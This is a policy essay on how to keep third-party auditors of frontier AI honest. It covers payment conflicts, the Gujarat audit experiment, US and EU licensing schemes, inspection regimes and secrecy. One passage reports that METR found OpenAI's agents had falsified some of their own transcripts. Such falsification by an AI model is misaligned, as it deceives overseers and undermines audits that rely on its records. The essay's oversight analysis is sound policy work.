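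However, higher ratings are not necessarily wrong. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974 because it knew too little about the companies. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and finds that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. A contract with the issuer should make it easier for an agency to get private information, and this benefit may have outweighed the loss of independence.

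Both findings could be true, because an agency can learn more about its clients and still favour the most valuable ones. Competition also seems to matter. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

Enough companies default on their bonds for investors to notice a credit rating agency that is often wrong, but an AI auditor could approve weak safeguards for years before anything went wrong. Even with bonds, many observers think that neither reputation nor the fear of penalties deters agencies from inflating ratings, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025).

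### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different rules produce more honest auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that could cause serious pollution have had to hire a private auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

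- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Other plants paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

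Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, perhaps because a modest pass attracts less attention than an excellent one. The readings for fine particles in smoke show this clearly:

| | Auditors' readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Repeat readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
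| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the scheme. These auditors became much more honest when the incentives changed, although psychologists had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial.

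The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings varied), mainly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so plants slightly above them had less reason to clean up. The size of the average fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

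Because the four measures were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison is between years rather than between randomly chosen groups. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even with some repeat checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid a low fee, they could not afford to take the readings.

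For AI, assigning auditors would be the easiest part to copy, and the accuracy bonus would be the hardest. A second team can measure the same chimney and get a similar number, but two teams of experts may disagree about a model's safeguards without either being careless. There would also be too few audits to rank the auditors. If six developers were each audited once a year, checking 20 per cent of the audits would mean about one repeat audit a year. Repeating a small part of every audit, such as a sample of the tests and interviews, would be better.

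### American rules on payment

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest held by the people who worked on it. The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has almost identical rules for compliance audits.

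These rules prevent the crudest abuses, such as a bonus for a clean report. But they don't address the $400,000 in the example above, which comes from the chance of another contract. A developer could pay the full fee for a critical report and then hire another auditor the next year. The audit provisions set no minimum fee or maximum term, and they don't require a developer to explain why it changed auditors. They also don't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count.

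Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard required audits at least as rigorous, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Under the House bill, the very largest developers would also choose the IVO that judges whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill leaves the detailed rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would require an annual report to Congress on how independent IVOs are from the AI industry, which would at least show whether they were becoming too close to developers.

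The White House accord has fewer safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls and then assess them. The criticism is correct, although Desai runs an audit firm that would benefit from rules favouring accredited assessors.

### Five remedies

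The audit firm example also helps compare the main remedies. Each row changes one thing in the example and keeps the rest the same.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns the auditor | The $400,000 gain disappears | The auditor may try to please the public body |
| Developers pay into a pool but still choose | None | A developer can still pick a lenient firm |
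| Limit on consecutive years with one client | The gain disappears in the last year | Other developers may reward leniency |
| Another team repeats 20 per cent of audits | The chance of exposure rises from 5 to 24 per cent, if a repeat always reveals leniency | Expert judgements are hard to repeat |
| Liability for bad audits | Honesty pays if the loss exceeds $8 million | A small firm may be unable to pay |

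**Assignment** deals with the problem most directly, but it could create a new one if officials gave the best work to auditors who told them what they wanted to hear. Drawing names at random from a list of qualified firms, as in Gujarat, would remove most of the officials' discretion. The list might be very short at first, and the public body would have to exclude any firm that also advised the developer.

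A pooled fee makes sense as an addition to assignment. It guarantees that the auditor gets paid whatever it finds, and the public body can set the fee high enough for a proper audit. On its own, a pooled fee changes who pays the auditor, but the developer still controls the next contract. A different payer also doesn't guarantee neutrality. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, though scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduces the bias.

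**Fixed terms** are the weakest of the five, at least when they cap how long an auditor can serve. Under Gujarat's old rules, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the audits were still unreliable. In AI, a cap would also force an auditor out just as it had learned how the company worked. A guaranteed minimum term is more promising, because a developer could not dismiss an auditor after its first critical report. But the pressure to please the developer would return as the term ran out, unless someone other than the developer chose the next auditor.

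Repeat checks are useful even when they miss a lot. If another team repeats 20 per cent of audits and notices only a quarter of the lenient ones it examines, the chance of exposure still rises from 5 to almost 10 per cent, which in the example is enough to make honest auditing more profitable than lenient auditing. The House bill would let the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This is a good power, but the bill does not say how often to use it or require a different IVO to do the work, and a repeat check by the original IVO would be nearly worthless.

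**Liability** works best when the damage is moderate and easy to trace to the audit. A catastrophe that costs billions would bankrupt most audit firms, and once a claim is large enough to bankrupt a firm, a larger one deters it no further. The House bill would protect a licensed IVO from almost all claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious physical injury, and the victim must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had knowingly lied in its report.

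Some protection from liability is reasonable, since few firms would accept a $1 million fee for work that exposed them to claims a thousand times larger. But full immunity for careless work leaves the loss of a licence as the main deterrent. Making IVOs liable for negligence up to a few times their fee, and without limit for deliberate deception, would preserve some of the incentive to be careful without deterring every firm from the work.

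A combination of random assignment, a pooled fee and partial repeat checks is the best-supported option, because it is close to what worked in Gujarat. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives, so no country has a long record of using such a system. Auditors and plants might have found ways around the new rules if the experiment had lasted ten years instead of two.

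### The case for letting developers choose

One argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that they know which outside teams understand their models, while an official might appoint a reputable accounting firm that has never tested one. This is a real advantage, particularly while so few people can do the work. But a developer can use the same knowledge to avoid the team most likely to find a problem. A public body with technical staff could judge competence well enough to make a list of qualified firms, and developers could nominate firms for it.

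Trust is another argument for letting developers choose their auditors, since employees may speak more openly to an auditor their company has chosen, and the company may show it more than the law requires. The study of bond ratings by issuer-paid agencies gives this some support. The Illinois law and the House bill reduce the need for goodwill because both entitle the auditor to the material it reasonably needs. But a right of access doesn't guarantee every kind of help, so an assigned auditor might learn less in its first year. If it stayed for several years, it could build the same trust without depending on the developer for its next contract.

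Letting the developer choose the auditor is also fast, as METR's prompt start at OpenAI showed, and a public tender could easily take longer. But the delay comes mostly from running a separate competition for each audit. A public body could approve a list of auditors in advance, agree fees and confidentiality terms with them, and draw a name on the day it needed one. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered in both years than the scheme could use, probably because it paid relatively well.

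A developer may still have a good reason to refuse a particular auditor, for instance if the auditor also works closely with a competitor. The public body could draw three names and let the developer reject one, giving its reasons in writing. A developer could sometimes use this to avoid a strict firm, but the public body would notice if it rejected the same firm every year.

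## Licensing and inspecting private auditors

A public body that draws auditors from an approved list has to decide which firms belong on it and later check whether they did the work properly. It therefore needs an entry test for new firms, a standard for their work, inspections of finished audits, and sanctions up to removal from the list.

Entry tests, inspections, shared standards and penalties depend on one another. An entry test shows what a firm can do, but a competent firm may still do a poor job for a client it wants to keep. Inspections can catch this only if the inspector and the auditor work to the same standard, because otherwise the inspector can only offer a second opinion. Firms can also ignore inspections that never lead to penalties.

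AI auditors face very little licensing or inspection so far. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* interviews people who check AI systems professionally. Shea Brown, who founded the firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first, because clients cannot tell which firms can do the work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she has to help her clients define a good result every time. This may be sensible for an insurer's chatbot, but a frontier developer would be helping to write the standard for its own audit. Fathom sponsored one of the California laws discussed below, and its interviewees would profit from a larger market. Older industries had the same problem, and some have decades of experience supervising auditors.

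### American accounting firms and their inspectors

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects finished audits and punishes misconduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget.

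The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they have about 100 or more listed clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. It lists 14 firms in the annual group, six of which belong to global networks. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*.

Inspectors review difficult areas, such as revenue, in some of a firm's audits. They check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, but they do not repeat the audit. The most common measure of a firm's performance is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor clearly lacked enough evidence. The table combines figures from Thomson Reuters, Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms* and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good*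 (2026). The "Big Four" are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, all inspected firms | Deficient audits, Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit of them was deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* reports that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a company correcting its accounts. The center represents the audit industry, but the distinction is fair and would be useful for AI. If an auditor tries three attacks on a safeguard and then declares it sound, an inspector can establish that three were too few without knowing whether the safeguard works.

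The fall to 8 per cent in 2025 is harder to interpret. EY's rate dropped from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article puts the odds that the last drop was due to chance at 1 in 6,000, assuming that the inspectors chose similar audits in both years. But the PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* warns that the selected audits are not a representative sample and that results are not necessarily comparable over time. The audits may have improved, the inspectors may have picked easier ones, or somebody may have softened the findings.

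The article suggests the last of these. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report, which the board can then revise. The reports on the Big Four's 2024 inspections all carried the same date, but those on the 2025 inspections were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. The article presents this explanation as speculation because the law keeps the whole process secret.

BDO, a smaller firm, reduced its deficiency rate from 86 per cent in 2023 to 60 and then 34, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Much of that improvement came before the board's new leadership arrived. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, so they evidently did not go easy on everyone. But this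 does little to answer the suspicion of leniency, which concerns the largest and most influential firms.

The board can punish a firm through publicity as well as fines. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private at first and publishes them if the firm does not fix the problems within 12 months, as it did in two cases in September 2026 (PCAOB 2026). This arrangement seems good for AI auditors too, because it gives a firm a reason to fix its methods before the criticisms become public.

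The board itself is in a weak position. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The board's penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law 2026, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*), but were still above the average for 2020 to 2024 (JD Supra, *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to revamp the inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board also planned to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

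A supervisor of AI auditors could avoid some of these difficulties. It could choose part of its sample at random each year, which would make the rates comparable. It could also publish how many of its inspectors' findings its leaders removed after a challenge, even if the findings had to stay secret. With perhaps a dozen audits a year, it could inspect all of them, so each firm would know that someone would read its working papers. The annual rate would then mean little, since one bad audit in 12 is already 8 per cent.

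### Breast implants with a valid certificate

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies check the riskier medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. National authorities approve the notified bodies, and manufacturers choose and pay them.

From 1997, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

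In its 2017 *Schmitt* judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU described what TÜV Rheinland had done. The auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. The purchase records alone would probably have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

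The court ruled that the law required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records only when they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. But an auditor who reads only the documents the manufacturer has prepared is unlikely to find such evidence. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The case shows why licensing alone is not enough. TÜV Rheinland was approved and experienced, and much of what it failed to do was not clearly part of its job.

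The EU tightened the rules in 2013 and then replaced them with the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers at least once a year, make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and test samples. Every notified body also had to reapply for approval. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now join the national authority in assessing each one, which makes it harder for a lenient country to approve a weak applicant.

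The stricter entry test led to a shortage of notified bodies. Only about 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect, compared with roughly 80 a decade earlier, and manufacturers had to queue. Partly because of the shortage, the EU in 2023 gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. AI auditing would start with far fewer firms. A government that sets a high entry standard from the start may therefore have to postpone the audits, so it would be better to license firms provisionally and inspect their early work closely.

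The surprise visits are also worth copying. An AI auditor could arrive unannounced, pick a model customers are using at that moment, and check that it is the one the developer submitted for testing, which is roughly equivalent to cutting open an implant.

### Audits of very large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a lighter approach, setting conditions for auditors without having a public body license them. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The platform picks the auditor and checks whether it meets the conditions. An auditor needs proven expertise and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. It may not sell the platform other services connected with the audited matters from a year before the audit until a year after it, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten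 years in a row.

The Big Four wrote most of the first reports, which appeared in late 2024. Most of the overall opinions were negative, even though the platforms had chosen and paid the auditors. Under the Commission's rules, a platform that fails a single obligation gets a negative overall opinion, and it is easier for an auditor to report one missing item in an advertising archive than to tell a client that its whole approach to risk is inadequate.

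Auditors also declined to reach conclusions on some obligations because the Commission was already investigating them. This is understandable, but these obligations were among those the public most wanted to know about. An AI law could prevent this by requiring auditors to report their evidence even when an official inquiry is open.

A platform that gets anything less than a fully positive report has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it will not. Its auditor is not accountable to anyone in a comparable way. If an audit is poor, the Commission can read it sceptically or question the platform, but the auditor has no licence that the Commission could withdraw.

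### The licence in the FRONTIER bill

Under the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs that judge the largest developers' safeguards. An applicant would have to submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them
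- how its methods would keep up with changes in AI and in the companies
- its subcontractors
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work

Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk. No plan could meet the second condition if "ensure" is taken literally, because an IVO can assess a model and recommend changes, but only the developer can make them. An official would have to read the word loosely or reject every applicant. A better test would be whether the plan is likely to detect unacceptable risks.

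The Under Secretary could form panels of experts on particular risks to advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel on biological risk, for instance, could say whether an applicant had thought of the right dangers.

The bill lists six findings that would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

| Finding | Likely evidence |
|---|---|
| The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | Documents, former staff |
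| The IVO departs from its plan in a way that impairs its work | Working papers |
| A change compromises its independence | Ownership and funding records |
| Models it verified fail to reach an acceptable level of risk | New tests, or an incident |
| Technology has made its methods obsolete | New tests, research |
| It has failed to meet its other legal obligations | Reports, deadlines |

The bill does not specify the evidence, so the second column is only a guess at what an official would need.

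An IVO can keep its licence after a model it verified fails if it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses, which works against the incentive to be lenient. But a cautious IVO could protect itself by listing every weakness it can imagine. The requirement to recommend adequate corrections limits this somewhat, because a list of vague concerns would not meet it.

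Revocation may be too severe to use often. If one of three licensed IVOs lost its licence, its clients would need a replacement at once, and the other two might lack the staff or have conflicts of interest. Something similar happened in accounting. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed as a result of the scandal, which left the largest companies with four big firms to choose from instead of five. An official who expects such disruption may be tempted to avoid the finding that would force a revocation.

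The bill allows the regulations to provide for corrective action as well as loss of the licence, so the Under Secretary could have milder options, such as barring a firm from taking new clients for a year or having another IVO check its next report. But the fines in this part of the bill apply to developers, not IVOs, and the protection from lawsuits removes most of the remaining pressure on IVOs. Congress should probably add fines for IVOs, so that officials have an option between a warning and closing the firm.

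The bill sets no regular cycle of inspections either. The Under Secretary could order repeat assessments and read an IVO's full reports and supporting material, which IVOs would have to keep for at least five years. But the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to do so in a year when no problems arise. Compliance auditors would get even less supervision, because they would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence.

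### Whether an agency could judge the plan without testing models

Officials could judge parts of the application fairly easily from documents, including who owns the applicant, where its money comes from, whom it employs, and whether it has a sensible procedure for following up its recommendations. Banking and accounting regulators do this kind of work every day.

A licensing body cannot tell how well an applicant's testing methods work just by reading the plan. Suppose an applicant proposes to test whether a model can help with biological weapons by using 500 questions and 20 days of questioning by experts. The plan could look thorough and still miss half of the dangerous abilities it is meant to find. To know how often it misses them, somebody has to try it on models whose abilities are already known.

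A panel of experts would help to exclude bad plans, but its members would mostly be judging written plans. The field is small, so many of the best-qualified people will work for a developer, the applicant or one of the applicant's competitors. An agency without its own testers would struggle to tell whether a panel member's criticism was honest or motivated by rivalry.

Models with planted dangerous abilities would be a better test of an applicant, but a handful would not be enough. If an applicant finds the ability in 8 of 10 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, so it might be excellent or might miss more than half. If it finds 40 of 50, the interval narrows to about 66 to 90 per cent, which is narrow enough to exclude a weak applicant. Making 50 such models and confirming that they have the abilities is a serious technical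 project. The agency would also need new models for each round, or applicants would learn what to look for.

The agency faces the same difficulty after it grants a licence, because auditing methods can become obsolete within months. In the summer of 2026, for example, METR discovered that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own transcripts, which weakened any plan that relied on those transcripts alone. An agency is likely to notice such a change earlier if it tests models itself than if it only reads reports and has to wait for somebody to publish the problem.

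An agency could supervise compliance audits without running its own tests, but it could not seriously judge whether an IVO's methods for finding dangerous abilities are adequate. It would not need to repeat every assessment, so a small testing team or a firm agreement with CAISI, which is in the same department, might be enough. This is also a reason for the government to keep doing some testing even if private auditors turn out to be better at it, because without it the government could not tell which private auditors are good.

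### Regulatory markets

Licensed private assessors are part of a more ambitious idea. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. They propose a division of labour:

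1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods will achieve this outcome.
3. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the private regulators' results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

A private regulator does more than an auditor because it also writes the detailed rules its clients must follow. One regulator might require a particular kind of test before release, while another might monitor a model continuously and require fewer tests. If they compete for clients, each has a reason to find cheaper ways to achieve the outcome the government sets, while a public agency with fixed rules has much less reason to do so. Clark has an interest in the design because his company would be regulated,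 but the argument's soundness doesn't depend on him.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to stop private regulators from competing on leniency, which New York's emissions stations seemed to do. A lenient regulator's clients would produce bad outcomes, and the regulator would lose its licence. As long as that threat is credible, the only safe way for a regulator to win clients is to reach the required outcome more cheaply.

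The strength of this reply depends on how often bad outcomes occur. Suppose self-driving cars under one private regulator cover 100 million miles a year, and the government accepts one serious crash per million miles. The government should then expect about 100 crashes a year, and with random variation the number would usually fall between 80 and 120. If a lenient regulator's clients have 130, the government will notice within a year.

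Now suppose that a private regulator approves AI safeguards that leave a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The probability that nothing happens for five years is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

The regulator would probably keep its licence throughout and win clients from stricter competitors. The government could set a substitute outcome that happens often enough to measure, such as the share of attacks that get past a safeguard. But somebody has to carry out the attacks, and a substitute is only useful if it tracks the danger.

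In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model the incentives of private regulators using evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. Paying regulators a bounty only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly in the model. Companies adapt to how closely the regulators look, so regulators have little left to catch and little reason to invest in better methods. The researchers recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This seems right, and it resembles the accuracy bonus in Gujarat. The government must also discover some of what the regulators missed, so the scheme again depends on public testers.

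Regulatory markets therefore look promising for common, measurable harms such as crashes, fraud or wrong medical advice. For rare catastrophes, they need so much public testing that they lose much of their appeal. The federal bill adopts roughly half of the idea. An IVO would propose its own methods and compete for clients, but the government asks for an acceptable balance of benefits and risks, which nobody can measure the way they can count crashes.

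### California, Virginia and the United Kingdom

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) confirms both signatures.

SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under the first version the state's attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models for renewable terms of three years. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Developers would have had a strong incentive to get certified, and just as strong an incentive to choose the body that granted certification most easily.

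Lawmakers dropped both features. By June 2026, the bill had a seven-member commission that would write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Technology trade associations opposed the bill. Lawmakers then removed the commission and the two standards as well.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider applicants' expertise, staff and independence, and must write procedures for suspending IVOs that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or suffer lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards.

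*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary, so no developer has to hire an IVO. A developer might still want an audit, because having had one is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm. This is a better rule than the original presumption because a court can give a careful audit more weight than a superficial one.

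Registration under AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors but requires less of them. From 1 January 2029, the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from selling an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law unless they have registered with the same agency. To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any qualifications, a description of up to 500 words, and an account of the standards it follows. The law does not require the agency to check the auditor's competence, and the public registry must state that registration is not an endorsement.

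The rules of conduct are more demanding. Auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their evidence for ten years, which would help an inspector if the state appointed one. Currently, the agency investigates when somebody complains, and it can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem.

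Earlier versions of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the client a few days later.

Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants can meet the law's requirements on independence and report contents by following their own professional rules. Complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy, which knows a good deal about conflicts of interest but presumably little about AI models. Big accounting firms may therefore find it easier to enter the market than specialist laboratories.

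Fees could have the same effect. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost the agency $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which is a small expense for Deloitte but perhaps too much for a non-profit with ten employees.

Virginia has not yet chosen a licensing design. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs) and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects legislators to consider the recommended law in early 2027.

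The UK government decided against licensing for the time being. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, it considered certifying individual professionals, certifying audit methods and accrediting firms. It preferred to start with professionals because the standards needed for the other two were too immature. It proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills auditors need, and an £11 million fund for better assurance methods.

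| Scheme | Status | Entry test | Regular inspection of finished audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER bill, IVOs | Introduced in July 2026 | Approval of a detailed plan | Not required |
| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by 2028 | Expertise and independence | Not required |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by 2029 | Registration only | Not required |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study under way | Undecided | Undecided |
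| UK roadmap | Government policy | Voluntary certificate planned | Not planned |

The British order is reasonable, because a certificate in a subject without agreed methods would mostly reward skill at passing the certification process rather than skill at auditing. But certifying individuals has a limited effect on a firm that wants to please its client, because a qualified person can still write a lenient report.

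The last column shows the biggest weakness in all of these schemes. The American accounting regime, despite its current troubles, at least sends inspectors to read the auditor's files. Illinois will require its first audits of frontier developers from January 2028, a year before California's registry has to open. Those audits would be a good place to begin inspections, since there will be few enough for a handful of experienced inspectors to read every one.

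## Who may see sensitive information

Anyone who inspects an auditor's files needs to see the same secrets as the auditor. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but an auditor who sees too little can't check much. Stein and colleagues treat sensitive information as a reason to give an audit to a public body. That argument is convincing for secrets that the government holds. For most other secrets, how an auditor handles the information matters more than who employs the auditor.

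### Five kinds of secret

| Information | Who a leak could harm | Who may lawfully hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and model internals | The developer, and the public if thieves run the model without safeguards | Anyone the developer allows, though export controls may exclude foreign staff |
| Dangerous test results, such as working instructions for a weapon | The public | Usually any auditor under contract; nuclear weapon designs are an exception |
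| Security arrangements | The developer, and the public if the leak helps thieves get the weights | Any auditor under contract |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | The developer and its investors | Any auditor under contract; officials with a legal right of access |
| Secret government knowledge of threats | The public and intelligence sources | People with a security clearance whose work requires it |

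The nuclear exception comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if no official helped produce it. A private tester who got a working design from a model might therefore have no right to keep it. How far the rule binds private people is unsettled. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Findings about biology or hacking do not automatically become secret.

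Stein and colleagues mention the concern that test results can also leak into the training data of later models. If a report lists dangerous questions with the best answers, the next model could learn the dangerous knowledge that the test was meant to detect.

### Do public bodies keep secrets better?

Public testers often have security clearances and secure buildings, and they have no other clients who might want a developer's methods, whereas a private auditor may work for two rival developers in the same year. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime, while a private auditor who is careless with them will more likely face a lawsuit.

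But public bodies also fail to protect sensitive information. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen the records of about 21.5 million people from the agency that ran its background checks. Leakers have come from both the public and private sectors. Edward Snowden worked for a private contractor when he copied National Security Agency (NSA) files in 2013, and Jack Teixeira, who posted military secrets online a decade later, served in the Air National Guard.

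The number of people with access may matter more than their employer. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 per cent for 20 people

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent for 200 people

Model weights or trade secrets could be safer with a private team of 20 in a guarded room than with a government task force of 200. The public has more at stake than the developer does in dangerous test results, so a public body should at least decide who may hold them and under what conditions, though it need not employ all of those people.

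### Nuclear secrets and the design of a test

An auditor without a clearance may not know what to ask a model about nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant physics is in textbooks, but some details a designer needs are secret. A tester who doesn't know those details can't tell whether a model has supplied a real one or made one up. The questions are also sensitive, because a precise list would reveal which details matter.

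Anthropic therefore went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear warheads. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Because Anthropic brought the model to the testers, the agency could ask its questions without revealing them to the company.

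Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes what the two sides did after a year of these tests:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.
3. Starting from example prompts supplied by the agency, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
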